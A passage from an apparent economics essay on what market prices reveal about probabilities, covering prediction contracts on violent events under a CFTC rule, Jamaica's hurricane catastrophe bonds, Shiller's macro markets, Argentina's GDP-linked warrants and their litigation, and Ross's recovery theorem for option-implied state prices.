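If the unrestricted contract had cost 28 cents, the same formula would have given 0.08/0.80, or a 10 percent chance of death. A reader can tell the second row of the table from the third using both prices, but not using either one alone. A ban on contracts that name death therefore achieves little if the law allows contracts that merely include it.

### The CFTC's 2026 rule

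The CFTC dealt with that possibility in its June proposal. In February it had withdrawn a 2024 plan to ban every contract in the listed categories automatically, and in March it had requested public comments in *Prediction Markets* (2026). Under the June proposal, a contract involves an activity if an event in that activity determines the payment. A contract on a missile strike on Kyiv would therefore involve war, but a contract on whether oil closes above $120 a barrel would not, however much war affects the oil price.

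A contract on whether Maduro is "out of office" would involve assassination, because it would pay out if he were assassinated. The exchange could avoid this by listing the exits that count, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death, and omitting assassination.

Read literally, the redrafted contract would settle as "no" after an assassination. If traders put the chance of a listed exit at 15 percent, the price is 15 cents whether they think an assassination is impossible or 45 percent likely. The redraft also gives holders of "no" an incentive to have the leader killed. When a resignation seems almost certain and "no" costs 5 cents, an assassination before the resignation would make that "no" worth a dollar. Under Kalshi's last-price clause, neither side could make that gain.

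The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, and it takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that the final text still tests a contract by what determines its settlement. The CFTC expects to reject contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war in the "overwhelming majority of cases", though there is no automatic ban, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). A review must begin within 10 days of listing and normally ends by day 90. If the CFTC has issued no order by then, the contract can stay on the market.

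That deadline resembles a provision of the June version that Shaw (2026) criticized in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*. Shaw argued that treating a failure to review as approval would make it harder for a future commission to protect the public. A separate October proposal, still pending, would write event contracts into the legal definition of a swap, a kind of contract the CFTC regulates (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). That proposal concerns whether states can regulate these markets rather than which deaths people can bet on.

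### How much information a ban loses

The CFTC thinks event contracts usually produce useful forecasts. It makes an exception for violence because the people who know about a plot are mostly insiders whom the law forbids to trade. This is in tension with its fear of leaks, since a market can leak a secret only if its price or someone's trades contain information. Both claims can be true if most insiders obey the law and a few do not. The price would then usually be a poor forecast, but it would occasionally serve as a warning to the target.

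Limits on stakes do not solve the problem. Suppose each trader may spend $100 on a security that costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the leader dies. An assassin could make at most $400, which is hardly a motive. But an analyst with good reason to put the chance of death at 50 percent could expect to make only $150, which would not pay for much research.

Manipulation is a less serious objection when outsiders know something about the event. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory market in which they paid some traders to push the price up. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were about as accurate as without the manipulators. But those traders had real information about the asset, and few honest traders would know enough about a secret attack to bet against the plotters. If the plotters spent $87,500 on 100,000 "no" contracts to push the price of a "yes" contract from 20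 cents to 5, they would lose all of it when the attack succeeded, but a government behind the plot could easily afford that.

A ban therefore probably loses little information about secret plots. It loses more about dangers that outsiders can judge, such as a leader's failing health or a visible military buildup, but polls can also collect those judgments. In forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared play-money markets with polls in which people gave probabilities and were later scored on their accuracy. When the answers were suitably weighted, the polls were at least as accurate as the markets. The polls also didn't pay anyone for a death, although a published forecast could still alert a target.

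## Storm damage and national income: contracts written on a published number

A government can legally insure itself against hurricanes, but somebody has to measure the damage before it can collect. Assessors may take months to inspect roads, crops and houses. The government can also affect the result, because it decides how well to maintain the roads beforehand and gains from a generous estimate afterward. A lender in a similar position can pay for an audit, as an earlier section explained. Alternatively, the government and its insurer can base the payout on a number that somebody else publishes anyway, such as the air pressure at the center of the storm, rather than on the damage.

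### Jamaica's hurricane bond

A catastrophe bond is a loan whose lenders lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. In return, they earn a high interest rate. The lenders hand over the money at the start, so the insured party doesn't have to worry that they will be unable to pay after the disaster.

In April 2024 the World Bank sold a bond of this kind to 15 investors, to back $150 million of insurance for Jamaica over four hurricane seasons (World Bank 2024). The bond paid a benchmark overnight interest rate plus 0.19 percent, roughly what a safe loan to the World Bank would have earned. Investors also received a risk margin of 7 percent a year, or $10.5 million on the whole bond, for taking on the hurricane risk.

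The contract divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. If a storm's center crosses a box while its pressure is at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives 30 to 100 percent of the $150 million, with a larger share for lower pressure. A modeling firm, AIR Worldwide, calculates the payment from data published by the US National Hurricane Center. Jamaica cannot change the pressure, and the Hurricane Center has no money at stake.

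Before the sale, investors saw a computer model's estimates of the risk. The model estimated a 2.34 percent chance that the bond would pay out anything in a given year and an average loss to investors of 1.5 percent of their money a year, according to *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*, the trade publication Artemis' record of the deal.

### Two hurricanes

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. The authorities declared the whole island a disaster area, as Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) recounts, but Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing. The bond divided the map into boxes and paid only if a storm's central pressure was low enough to meet the threshold for a box it crossed. Beryl's central pressure was 959 millibars when it came closest to the coast, and then rose to 965. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe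 bond appears safe* reports that the storm's center crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940. The next box had a threshold of 960. Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, estimates that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometers farther north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

Basis risk is the risk that a contract's payment does not match the loss the buyer wanted to cover. A slow, wet storm might flood half the island without triggering the bond, while a more intense one might cross a nearly empty part of the map and trigger a $45 million payment for little damage. Moving Beryl 15 kilometers would have changed the damage somewhat but raised the payment from nothing to 30 percent of the bond.

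The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) treated the lack of a payout as evidence of bad design, and noted that investors were earning about 15 percent on such bonds when no payout was triggered. Meenan argues that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. Jamaica had bought the bond for storms expected about once in 42 years, and Beryl was only the country's fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, with losses of about $200 million, or 1.1 percent of GDP. The government planned to cover smaller storms with its own reserves, a line of credit and a Caribbean insurance pool, which paid $26.9 million for Beryl.

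Meenan's argument is a good defense of the overall plan. Meenan also quotes Jamaica's finance ministry, which said it never expected every storm to trigger every instrument, but that is weaker evidence because the ministry said it after the bond had failed to pay. The lack of a payout after Beryl was basis risk if the bond was meant to cover serious hurricane damage, but not if it was meant to cover only the worst storm in a generation.

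Hurricane Melissa was such a storm. It hit Jamaica in October 2025 with a central pressure of 892 millibars, which had risen only to about 921 when the storm left the north coast. The World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million, and the money arrived by December. The Caribbean pool paid nearly $92 million more, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025).

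*Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You) describes the two storms as two sides of one bargain, in which the buyer accepts basis risk in exchange for fast payment under fixed rules. Apart from basis risk, the bond was also small relative to the damage from Melissa. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put the physical damage at about $8.8 billion, so even a full payout covered less than 2 percent of it.

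### What the margin paid for

The risk margin, which is the market price of this insurance, was 7 percent a year when the model's average loss was 1.5 percent. Jamaica has now had three such bonds. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond* sets out the terms of the 2021 bond, and its *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) sets out those of the latest.

| Year of issue | Size | Modeled chance of a payout | Modeled average loss | Risk margin | Chance of a payout if the margin only covered average losses |
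|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $185 million | 2.37% | 1.52% | 4.40% | 6.9% |
| 2024 | $150 million | 2.34% | 1.50% | 7.00% | 10.9% |
| 2026 | $200 million | 3.86% | 2.48% | 6.75% | 10.5% |

The last column shows what someone would conclude by reading the price as a probability. In the model, a payout on the 2024 bond takes an average of 1.5/2.34, or 64 percent, of the investors' money. If investors asked only to break even, a margin of 7 percent would mean that they expected a payout in 7/0.64, or about 11, years out of a hundred. In the model, a payout occurs in about two years out of a hundred.

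Changes in the margin are no better a guide. Between 2021 and 2024 the modeled risk hardly moved, but the margin rose by 59 percent, which Meenan attributes to market conditions. Funds that specialize in these bonds had lost money when Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022 and were asking more for hurricane risk everywhere. In 2026 the modeled chance of a payout was much higher than in 2024, but the margin was slightly lower. The World Bank had switched to a different modeling firm, so part of the increase in modeled risk may come from the change of model.

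An investor who believed the 2024 model and just broke even after allowing for risk would have to value a dollar lost to a Jamaican hurricane at nearly five times an average dollar (7/1.5 is about 4.7). That would be strange for someone with a little of the bond in a large, varied portfolio, because a storm in Jamaica would barely change their wealth. It is less strange for the specialist funds that bought two thirds of the issue, because they hold many hurricane bonds and a season that costs them money in Jamaica may also cost them money in Florida. Investors may also have thought the model too optimistic, or wanted compensation for owning something they could not sell quickly. The margin combines all these factors, so it does not show how much each contributed.

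We can infer even less from the price about the probability of damage. If storms as costly as Beryl occur about once every five years, and the bond pays out in 2.34 percent of years, it pays out for at most about one in nine of them. If Jamaica doubled the number of houses on its coast, the likely damage would double but the chance of a payout would stay the same.

Traders understood that they were betting on a measurement. Some dealers marked the bond down slightly after Beryl had passed, when the damage was done and only the published figures were still uncertain. Artemis' *Jamaica cat bond price down slightly* suggests that this reflected a small chance that meteorologists would revise the storm's recorded track or pressure.

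### Robert Shiller's macro markets

For most people, a hurricane is a smaller financial risk than a few bad decades for their country or occupation. In *Macro Markets* (1993), the economist Robert Shiller pointed out that investors could trade claims on company profits, but not on the wages and house values that make up most of people's wealth. He proposed new markets in national incomes, the average incomes of occupations, and house prices.

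The alternative, a policy on one's own wages, has two problems. *Moral hazard* is the tendency of insured people to take less care, or make less effort, when the insurer cannot see what they do. A worker who will receive 90 percent of any lost pay has little reason to look hard for another job. *Adverse selection* occurs when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, so the policy attracts the people most likely to claim.

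For example, an insurer offers $40,000 to anyone who loses their job. Half of the workers have a 5 percent chance of losing it and half have a 20 percent chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. It would break even on the whole group at a premium of $5,000. Workers in safe jobs would receive only $2,000 on average, so many of them will decline, and the insurer must raise the premium toward $8,000 for those who remain. Governments can run unemployment insurance partly because they make everyone join. Insurers also struggle to find out what people earn, and hidden income also makes it hard to infer people's beliefs from their bets, as a later section explains.

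National income largely avoids these problems. A teacher cannot lower it noticeably by working less, and has no private knowledge of where it is heading. Shiller's main proposal was a security that would pay its owner a tiny fixed fraction of a country's income every year, forever. On behalf of their members, pension funds and insurers could sell claims on their own country's income and buy claims on other countries' incomes.

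A teacher who earns $50,000, and whose pay tends to follow national income, could use a pension fund to take a position that pays $500 for each percentage point by which national income falls short of forecasts and costs $500 for each point by which it exceeds them. If national income is 4 points short, the $2,000 payment makes up for a 4 percent pay cut. But if the school closes during a boom, the teacher loses the job and also owes money on the contract. Basing payments on a published number removes moral hazard and adverse selection but, as in Jamaica, leaves basis risk.

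Shiller also hoped that the prices would be informative. The price of a perpetual claim on national income would depend on expected growth, but not on that alone. If income grows at a steady rate, a standard formula gives

price = next year's payment / (discount rate − growth rate),

where the discount rate is the return that investors require. A claim that will pay $1 next year is worth $50 if investors require 5 percent and expect growth of 3 percent. It is also worth $50 if they require 4 percent and expect growth of 2 percent. The required return includes compensation for an asset that pays least in bad times, when money is scarce. The price would therefore mix beliefs about growth with the value of money in a slump, and with beliefs about how statisticians will measure income decades from now.

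### The attempts to trade them

Nobody has created a lasting market in perpetual claims on national income. Exchanges and banks have tried several smaller versions of the idea.

In 1991 a London exchange listed futures on British property prices. It closed them within months, after officials had arranged sham trades to make the market look busier than it was. From 2002 Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank ran auctions of contracts on American economic statistics, such as the monthly change in employment. Refet Gürkaynak and Justin Wolfers found that the prices predicted the figures slightly better than surveys of economists did, and they found little sign that attitudes to risk distorted the prices. The lack of distortion makes sense because one month's employment figure hardly affects anyone's wealth. For the same reason, few people needed the protection, and the auctions ended after a few years.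 Kalshi now lists similar short-term contracts on growth and inflation.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched futures on house prices in ten American cities in May 2006, using an index Shiller had developed with Karl Case. The timing was good, since prices in those cities were about to fall by roughly a third, but trading was thin from the start. Homeowners who wanted protection needed somebody to take the other side, and few investors wanted to. When sellers outnumber buyers, the futures price has to fall below the expected index to attract buyers. If the index stands at 100 and the futures price is 95, traders may expect a 5 percent fall, or they may expect no change and want a 5 percent discount for bearing the risk. Traders can correct a gold futures price that is out of line by buying or short-selling gold, but they cannot buy or short-sell a house price index.

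Shiller's company, MacroMarkets, tried to reach ordinary investors with MacroShares, which came in pairs of an "up" fund and a "down" fund, both holding safe short-term assets. When the index rose, the "up" fund gained a claim on the "down" fund's assets, and when it fell, the "down" fund gained a claim on the "up" fund's. The two funds therefore already held the money to cover either side's gains. A pair linked to oil closed in 2008 after the oil price rose so far that the "down" fund lost most of its value. A pair linked to house prices opened in 2009, attracted little money and closed within a year.

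### Argentina's growth-linked warrants

Argentina ran the largest experiment with claims on a country's income. In 2005 it was restructuring about $94 billion of defaulted debt, and creditors were giving up around 75 percent of what it owed them. Some of them thought Argentina's growth forecasts were too pessimistic. To make the offer more attractive, Argentina added a security, usually called a warrant, that would pay only if the economy did well. It issued more in 2010.

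The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) sets out the terms of the euro-denominated warrants. A chart gives a base level of real GDP, the country's output adjusted for inflation, for each year from 2005 to 2034. Argentina owes a payment for a year if real GDP is above the chart's level and grew faster than the chart's figures for that year. All holders together share 5 percent of the excess, until total payments reach 48 percent of the warrants' face value.

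Statisticians remove inflation by valuing each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, which was 1993 in the chart. As an economy changes, they adopt a later base year and update their methods, and the new figures can differ greatly from the old ones. Argentina's move from a 1993 base year to 2004 raised its measured GDP by about 27 percent for reasons unrelated to inflation. Growth in 2008 was 6.76 percent in the old series and 3.10 percent in the new one.

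In March 2014 Argentina's statistics institute, which comes under the Ministry of Economy, published GDP for 2013 in 2004 prices and stopped using 1993 prices. In the new series, growth was 2.93 percent. The ministry compared this with the 3.22 percent in the chart and announced that it owed nothing for 2013.

If the base year changed, a clause in the warrants required multiplying the chart's figure for "such Reference Year" by that year's GDP in the new prices divided by its GDP in 1993 prices. Argentina read this as a single adjustment using the 2012 figures, which raised every level in the chart by the same proportion and left its growth rates unchanged. The investors read it as a separate adjustment for each year.

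It is easy to see what the investors' reading does. Let N be a year's GDP in the new prices, O its GDP in 1993 prices and B the figure in the chart. The adjusted figure is B × N/O, and GDP exceeds it when

N > B × N/O, which is the same as O > B.

The new series cancels out, and it cancels out of the growth test in the same way. On this reading, Argentina owes money exactly when it would have under the old base year.

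Argentina objected that nobody would want to tie payments to 1993 methods for 30 years, and that under the investors' reading it might have to pay during a recession. Experts on both sides agreed that no statistics office had maintained an outdated series this way. The investors replied that Argentina was comparing growth in one series with a target from another, and that Argentina's reading would let a debtor change how much it owed by choosing when to change the base year. Both readings would produce odd results in some years, but only the investors' reading fits the wording of the clause well.

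In April 2023 Mr Justice Picken ruled for the investors in the High Court case *Palladian Partners v Argentina*. He ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023). Argentina had to deposit €310 million before it could appeal, as Mondaq's *Cry for Argentina* reports. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

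Argentina still has not paid most of the money. In March 2026 the investors' lawyers put the debt at about €1.6 billion in Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026). According to Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026), the analyst Sebastián Maril was still disputing the economy minister's view in July that this was a legal problem rather than a financing one, arguing that a final judgment is simply a debt.

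### When the debtor publishes the number

The investors had also accused Argentina of calculating GDP for 2013 in bad faith. Picken did not need to decide that question, and the known facts do not settle it. Argentina began collecting data for the new series in 2004, before it issued the warrants, and the International Monetary Fund had been pressing it to replace the old series, which the Fund thought overstated GDP. But a gap of 0.29 percentage points between two growth rates saved the government more than a billion euros, and one of its ministries had chosen how to adjust the chart.

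The moral hazard that Shiller's markets were meant to avoid returns when a government is a party to the contract. No single worker can influence published national income, but a government can, even without falsifying anything, because it has to make many reasonable choices about what to count and when to update its methods. Jamaica's bond does not have this weakness because a foreign weather agency publishes the pressure readings. A country could ask an outside body to calculate its GDP, but that body would still depend on the country for most of the data.

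After the judgment, the dispute moved from the formula to the data. The investors' reading of the contract requires GDP in 1993 prices until the warrants expire, and the court ordered Argentina to produce this series, which exists only because of the contract. In March 2026 the investors went back to court over the figures that Argentina had published for 2014 to 2024. They complain that the new series starts 12.5 percent below the level that the court had found for 2013, and they estimate that Argentina owes a further €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022.

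All this affected what a warrant's price could reveal about growth. On one day in December 2021 the dollar warrants rose by as much as 107 percent, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentine warrants more than double after ruling favours Aurelius* (2021). A New York court had ordered Argentina to show the hedge fund Aurelius how it had calculated its statistics, and there was no major news about the economy.

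A simplified warrant with one possible payment of $100 shows how this can happen. Traders see a 5 percent chance that growth will be so strong that Argentina admits it owes the money. They see a 50 percent chance that it owes the money only on the investors' reading, and a 30 percent chance that a court would then agree with the investors. They also think Argentina would pay 80 percent of whatever it owes. Ignoring interest and attitudes to risk, the warrant is worth

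(0.05 + 0.50 × 0.30) × 0.80 × $100 = $16.

If traders raise the chance of winning in court from 30 to 70 percent, the price doubles to $32, even though their growth forecasts haven't changed. The actual price also depends on how much holders value money in a boom. Many of the original holders were Argentinian, and a payment that arrives only when their own economy is thriving is worth less to them than its expected value.

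### Why enforceable contracts still fail to trade

Courts could enforce nearly all of these contracts, and did so against Argentina. Yet most of the markets Shiller proposed don't exist, and several that opened have closed.

Liquidity, the ease of trading quickly without moving the price, is part of the reason. Traders prefer a market where many others already trade, so a new contract attracts few users because it starts with few. It also competes with older contracts that remove some of the same risk. Deborah Black argued in *Success and Failure of Futures Contracts* (1986) that hedgers weigh the extra risk a new contract would remove against the extra cost of trading it. If an existing contract removes 60 percent of a fund's risk for a fee of 0.1 percent, the fund may stay with it even if a new one would remove 90 percent for a fee of 2 percent.

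Somebody also has to pay to set up the market, which means building an index, satisfying regulators, paying dealers to quote prices in the early months and explaining the product to first-time users. If the product succeeds, a competitor can copy it without having paid for the failures. Even Jamaica's bonds, which have an experienced issuer and a willing buyer, have had outside help. Hong Kong's insurance regulator supported the 2024 issue financially, and the World Bank expected a grant from Singapore's monetary authority toward the costs of the 2026 one. Bermuda's rules, which govern about 85 percent of the market for such securities, add a legal obstacle. They allow the companies that issue the securities to insure only other insurers and a few approved bodies, so most governments and businesses need an intermediary. Bermuda's regulator proposed relaxing this restriction in January 2026.

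Sujoy Mukerji and Jean-Marc Tallon offered a less obvious explanation in *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets* (2001). Economists call a situation ambiguous when people do not know the odds, and risky when they do. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever color wins. In one common model of ambiguity aversion, a person considers every set of odds that seems reasonable and judges each choice by the set that makes it look worst.

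Mukerji and Tallon studied securities whose payments depend partly on something unrelated to anyone's income. For example, suppose a buyer would pay up to $36 for a contract that protects against a recession, and a seller would accept anything over $31, so they can agree on a price. But a change in statistical methods might make the contract pay $10 too much or $10 too little. If both know that the two errors are equally likely, the errors average to zero, and buyer and seller will still trade unless they strongly dislike the added risk.

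But they may be unsure of the odds and think the chance of an overpayment could be anything from 30 to 70 percent. The average error then lies between −$4 and +$4. The buyer fears underpayment and will now offer only $32. The seller fears overpayment and wants at least $35. They do not trade, although both would like to share the risk of a recession and neither cares about statistical methods for their own sake.

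Buyers usually deal with unrelated errors by spreading their money over many contracts. If the odds are known and even, the errors nearly cancel for a buyer who holds small amounts of a hundred such contracts on different countries. Spreading the money doesn't help the cautious buyer, who still expects to lose $4 on each of the hundred contracts under the worst odds. Mukerji and Tallon proved that, with enough ambiguity of this kind, people stop trading such securities and share less risk than they would if they knew the odds.

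It is hard to tell how much of the missing trade ambiguity explains, because high trading costs would also leave a market empty. Ambiguity also doesn't always stop people from trading. Investors bought Jamaica's bond even though nobody knows the true odds of a storm like Melissa, and part of their 7 percent margin may compensate them for not knowing. If ambiguity is what keeps a market empty, the observer lacks both a price and a single probability to infer from it. The buyer in the example has only a range for the probability of an overpayment, from 30 to 70 percent, so even a perfect record of their offers would not reveal a single figure.

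## Share-index options: what a market with many securities still leaves out

Unlike Shiller's house-price futures, options on share indexes attract many traders. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (Zhuang, 2026) uses options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On a typical date between 2013 and 2023, it has usable quotes for 100 or more options with the same expiry date. With so many contracts on one index, traders can come close to building an Arrow security for every level the index might reach.

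A call option on an index pays the amount by which the index ends above a fixed level, called the strike, and nothing if it ends below. A put option pays the amount by which the index ends below the strike.

### From call prices to state prices

In 1976 the economist Stephen Ross proved that if some portfolio of existing securities is worth a different amount in every state, call options on that portfolio are enough to complete the market. Suppose an index will end at 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120. A call with a strike of 110 pays only at 120. A call with a strike of 100 pays 10 at 110 and 20 at 120, so a trader who buys one 100 call and sells two 110 calls receives money only at 110. The trader can repeat this for each lower level until every level has a position that pays only there.

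Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger turned this into a formula in 1978. Raising the strike by a dollar costs the holder a dollar in every state where the index ends above it. The call's price therefore falls by the price of a security on "the index ends above the strike". The difference between two such falls, at neighboring strikes, is the price of a security on the index ending between them. In symbols,

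p(K) = C″(K),

where C(K) is the price of a call with strike K, C″ is its second derivative, and p(K) is the state price per point of the index.

In practice, option strikes are some distance apart. Suppose calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 13, 6 and 2. A trader who buys one 90 call, sells two 100 calls and buys one 110 call pays 13 − 12 + 2 = 3.

| Index at expiry | One call at 90 | Two calls at 100, sold | One call at 110 | Total |
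|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 105 | 15 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 110 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 30 | −40 | 10 | 0 |

The spread costs 3 and pays at most 10. If the index can end only at multiples of ten, a tenth of this spread is the Arrow security on 100, and its price is 0.3. If the index can end anywhere, the spread also pays when the index ends near 100, and strikes closer together would narrow that range.

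Small errors in option prices cause proportionally larger errors in state prices. If the true price of the middle call is 6.25, the state price is 0.25, so a 4 percent error in one option price produces a 17 percent error in the state price. If the call cost 8, the spread would cost −1, and traders would be paid to take a position that can never lose money. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve through the quotes first, but according to *Convex Order and Arbitrage* (2025), this is difficult and the fitted prices may themselves allow arbitrage.

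### Distant levels and events that leave the index unchanged

Options do not give separate prices for index levels beyond the highest and lowest traded strikes. Suppose the highest strike is 110 and the interest rate is zero. Buying the 100 call and selling the 110 call costs 4 and pays 10 if the index ends at 110 or above, so a security on "110 or above" costs 0.4. The 110 call pays at every level above 110, and its price of 2 does not show how that value is divided among them. The price is consistent with a state price of 0.2 for 120, where the call pays 10, or 0.02 for 210, where it pays 100, with a state price of zero for every other level above 110 in each case. Similarly, if the lowest strike is 90, put prices do not distinguish a small fall below 90 from a collapse.

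More strikes would narrow that gap, but no number of them would help with an event that leaves the index unchanged. Every index option pays the same amount under "war and the index at 100" as under "peace and the index at 100", so the market treats the two as a single event. As with the archer's drunkenness, a security on war could cost anything from 0 to 1 without creating an arbitrage. A war might well lower the index, but a security that pays when the index falls also pays when it falls for other reasons.

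Options on a second asset help only partly. Suppose the index will end at 80 or 100 and a barrel of oil at 60 or 120. If a security that pays when the index is low costs 0.3, and one that pays when oil is expensive also costs 0.3, a security that pays only when both happen could cost anything from 0 to 0.3. Options on a basket of one unit of each would determine that price, because the basket is worth a different amount in each of the four states: 140, 160, 200 or 220. They would still not distinguish war from peace if oil and share prices were the same in both.

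### Ross's recovery theorem

Even where options do supply a state price, it combines belief with the value of money in that state. Researchers have usually separated the two by assuming a utility function or by comparing option prices with past returns. A person's own purchases can also help, as the next section explains. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, showed that state prices alone are enough under these assumptions:

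- There is no arbitrage, and the economy is always in one of a finite number of states. It can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The price of a dollar in a given state next period depends on the current state but not on the date.
- The discount factor for a move from state i to state j has the form δ × hⱼ/hᵢ, where δ is a constant that measures patience and h is a positive number attached to each state, such as marginal utility.

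Ross calls the last assumption transition independence. It means that the value of a dollar depends on where the economy is, and not on the route it took. If fᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j, the state price is then

pᵢⱼ = δ × (hⱼ/hᵢ) × fᵢⱼ.

Take an economy that is either good or bad, with these prices for a dollar next year:

| | Next year good | Next year bad |
|---|---|---|
| This year good | 0.76 | 0.38 |
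| This year bad | 0.2375 | 0.475 |

Let m be marginal utility in the bad state as a multiple of marginal utility in the good state. Starting from a good year, the probabilities of a good and a bad year are 0.76/δ and 0.38/(δm). Starting from a bad year, they are 0.2375m/δ and 0.475/δ. Each pair must sum to one, so

δ = 0.76 + 0.38/m and δ = 0.475 + 0.2375m.

Only m = 2 and m = −0.8 satisfy both equations. Marginal utility cannot be negative, so m is 2 and δ is 0.95. A good year is followed by another with probability 0.8 and by a bad one with probability 0.2. After a bad year, good and bad years are equally likely. The risk-neutral probability of a bad year after a good one is 0.38/1.14, or 33 percent. Allowing for the greater value of money in bad years lowers it to 20 percent. The algebra is longer with more states, but the Perron–Frobenius theorem on positive matrices implies that exactly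 one solution still has every h positive.

All the information about risk attitudes comes from differences in interest rates between states. A sure dollar next year costs 1.14 in the good state and 0.7125 in the bad one, so the interest rates are about −12 and +40 percent. Ross proved that if the interest rate is the same in every state, the recovered probabilities equal the risk-neutral ones. They would then imply no risk aversion, even if investors were terrified of a slump. Mu (2022), in *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates*, found that the recovered and risk-neutral probabilities were also close in an example with market interest rates.

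The second row of the table is also hard to observe, because in a good year nobody quotes the prices that would apply in a bad one. Ross inferred such prices from options with later expiry dates. In the example, a dollar in a good state two years from now costs 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.38 × 0.2375 = 0.668. An observer who knows that price and the first row can solve for 0.2375, the price in a bad year of a dollar in a good state one year later.

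Ross applied the method to a bank's quotes for S&P 500 options on April 27, 2011, using 11 levels of the index. The recovered chance of a fall of more than 32 percent within six months was 1.2 percent, against 0.08 percent in simulations based on returns since 1960. The recovered average return was about 6 percent a year, compared with a historical average of 10 percent. Ross presented this as an illustration, and some other results were odd. With quarterly data, δ came out at 1.0018, which would mean that people prefer to wait for their money.

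### Other beliefs that fit the same prices

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, object to transition independence. Without it, an observer can multiply each probability by a positive number, provided each row still sums to one, and divide the matching discount factor by the same number without changing any prices. Ross's assumption selects one of these combinations of probabilities and discount factors, which need not be the one investors have in mind.

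The four prices in the example also fit an economy in which bad years do lasting damage. Suppose investors have logarithmic utility and the same patience, 0.95. The price of a dollar after each move is then 0.95 times the probability of that move, divided by the ratio of new consumption to old.

| Move | State price | Probability, Ross's solution | Consumption, Ross's solution | Probability, lasting damage | Consumption, lasting damage |
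|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good to good | 0.76 | 80% | No change | 84% | +5% |
| Good to bad | 0.38 | 20% | −50% | 16% | −60% |
| Bad to good | 0.2375 | 50% | +100% | 55% | +120% |
| Bad to bad | 0.475 | 50% | No change | 45% | −10% |

In Ross's solution, consumption halves when a bad year begins and doubles when a good year follows, returning to its starting level. If the damage lasts, a bad year followed by a good one leaves people 12 percent poorer (0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88). Investors in that economy put the chance of a bad year after a good one at 16 percent, but the recovery method would still give 20 percent, because it treats their fear of permanent loss as a belief that losses are more likely.

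This objection is serious because permanent shocks to consumption are standard in economic models. Ross had pointed out a related problem, that option prices cannot reveal the average growth rate if growth is random but does not depend on the current state. Borovička and colleagues add that the method can fail even without permanent shocks if people care about bad news about their distant future as well as their current consumption. They still consider the recovered probabilities useful for showing how investors price risk over very long periods, but these probabilities are not investors' beliefs.

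### Tests against later returns

Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, applied the method to S&P 500 options on 380 monthly dates from 1986 to 2017. For each date, they recovered a probability distribution for the next month's return and noted where the actual return fell in it. If the probabilities were right, a tenth of the actual returns should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on.

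Jackwerth and Menner tried four versions of the method and four statistical tests. All 16 results had p-values below 0.05, meaning that a mismatch so large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the recovered probabilities were correct. Two simpler methods passed every test. One was based on an investor with a constant level of risk aversion and had p-values from 0.088 to 0.594. The other used the past five years of returns and no option prices, and had p-values from 0.663 to 0.939. The risk-aversion method had a small advantage, since Jackwerth and Menner chose its level of risk aversion using the same years of data.

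Ross's theorem concerns investors' beliefs, which can be wrong, so a mismatch between the recovered probabilities and later returns does not prove that the method misread those beliefs. The implausible interest rates it implies are a more serious problem. On February 17, 2010, the basic version produced monthly rates ranging from −98 to 576 percent across states. When Jackwerth and Menner limited the rates to between 0 and 11 percent a month, the recovered probabilities were almost the same as the risk-neutral ones. A version with machine learning passed the four tests, but its monthly rates reached 6,207 percent, and Jackwerth and Menner attribute the pass partly to noise.

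Ross's method works only if the part of the discount factor that reflects permanent shocks is constant. Gurdip Bakshi and colleagues studied options on long-term bonds and found that this part varies over time.

### Ranges of belief instead of a single estimate

More recent research often uses data from outside the options market or assumptions about investors again. Zhuang assumes an investor who holds the whole market and whose marginal utility is 1 divided by the square of wealth, like the more risk-averse trader in the background section. Zhuang then derives a range of beliefs by considering every set of state prices under which each option's value lies between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell it.

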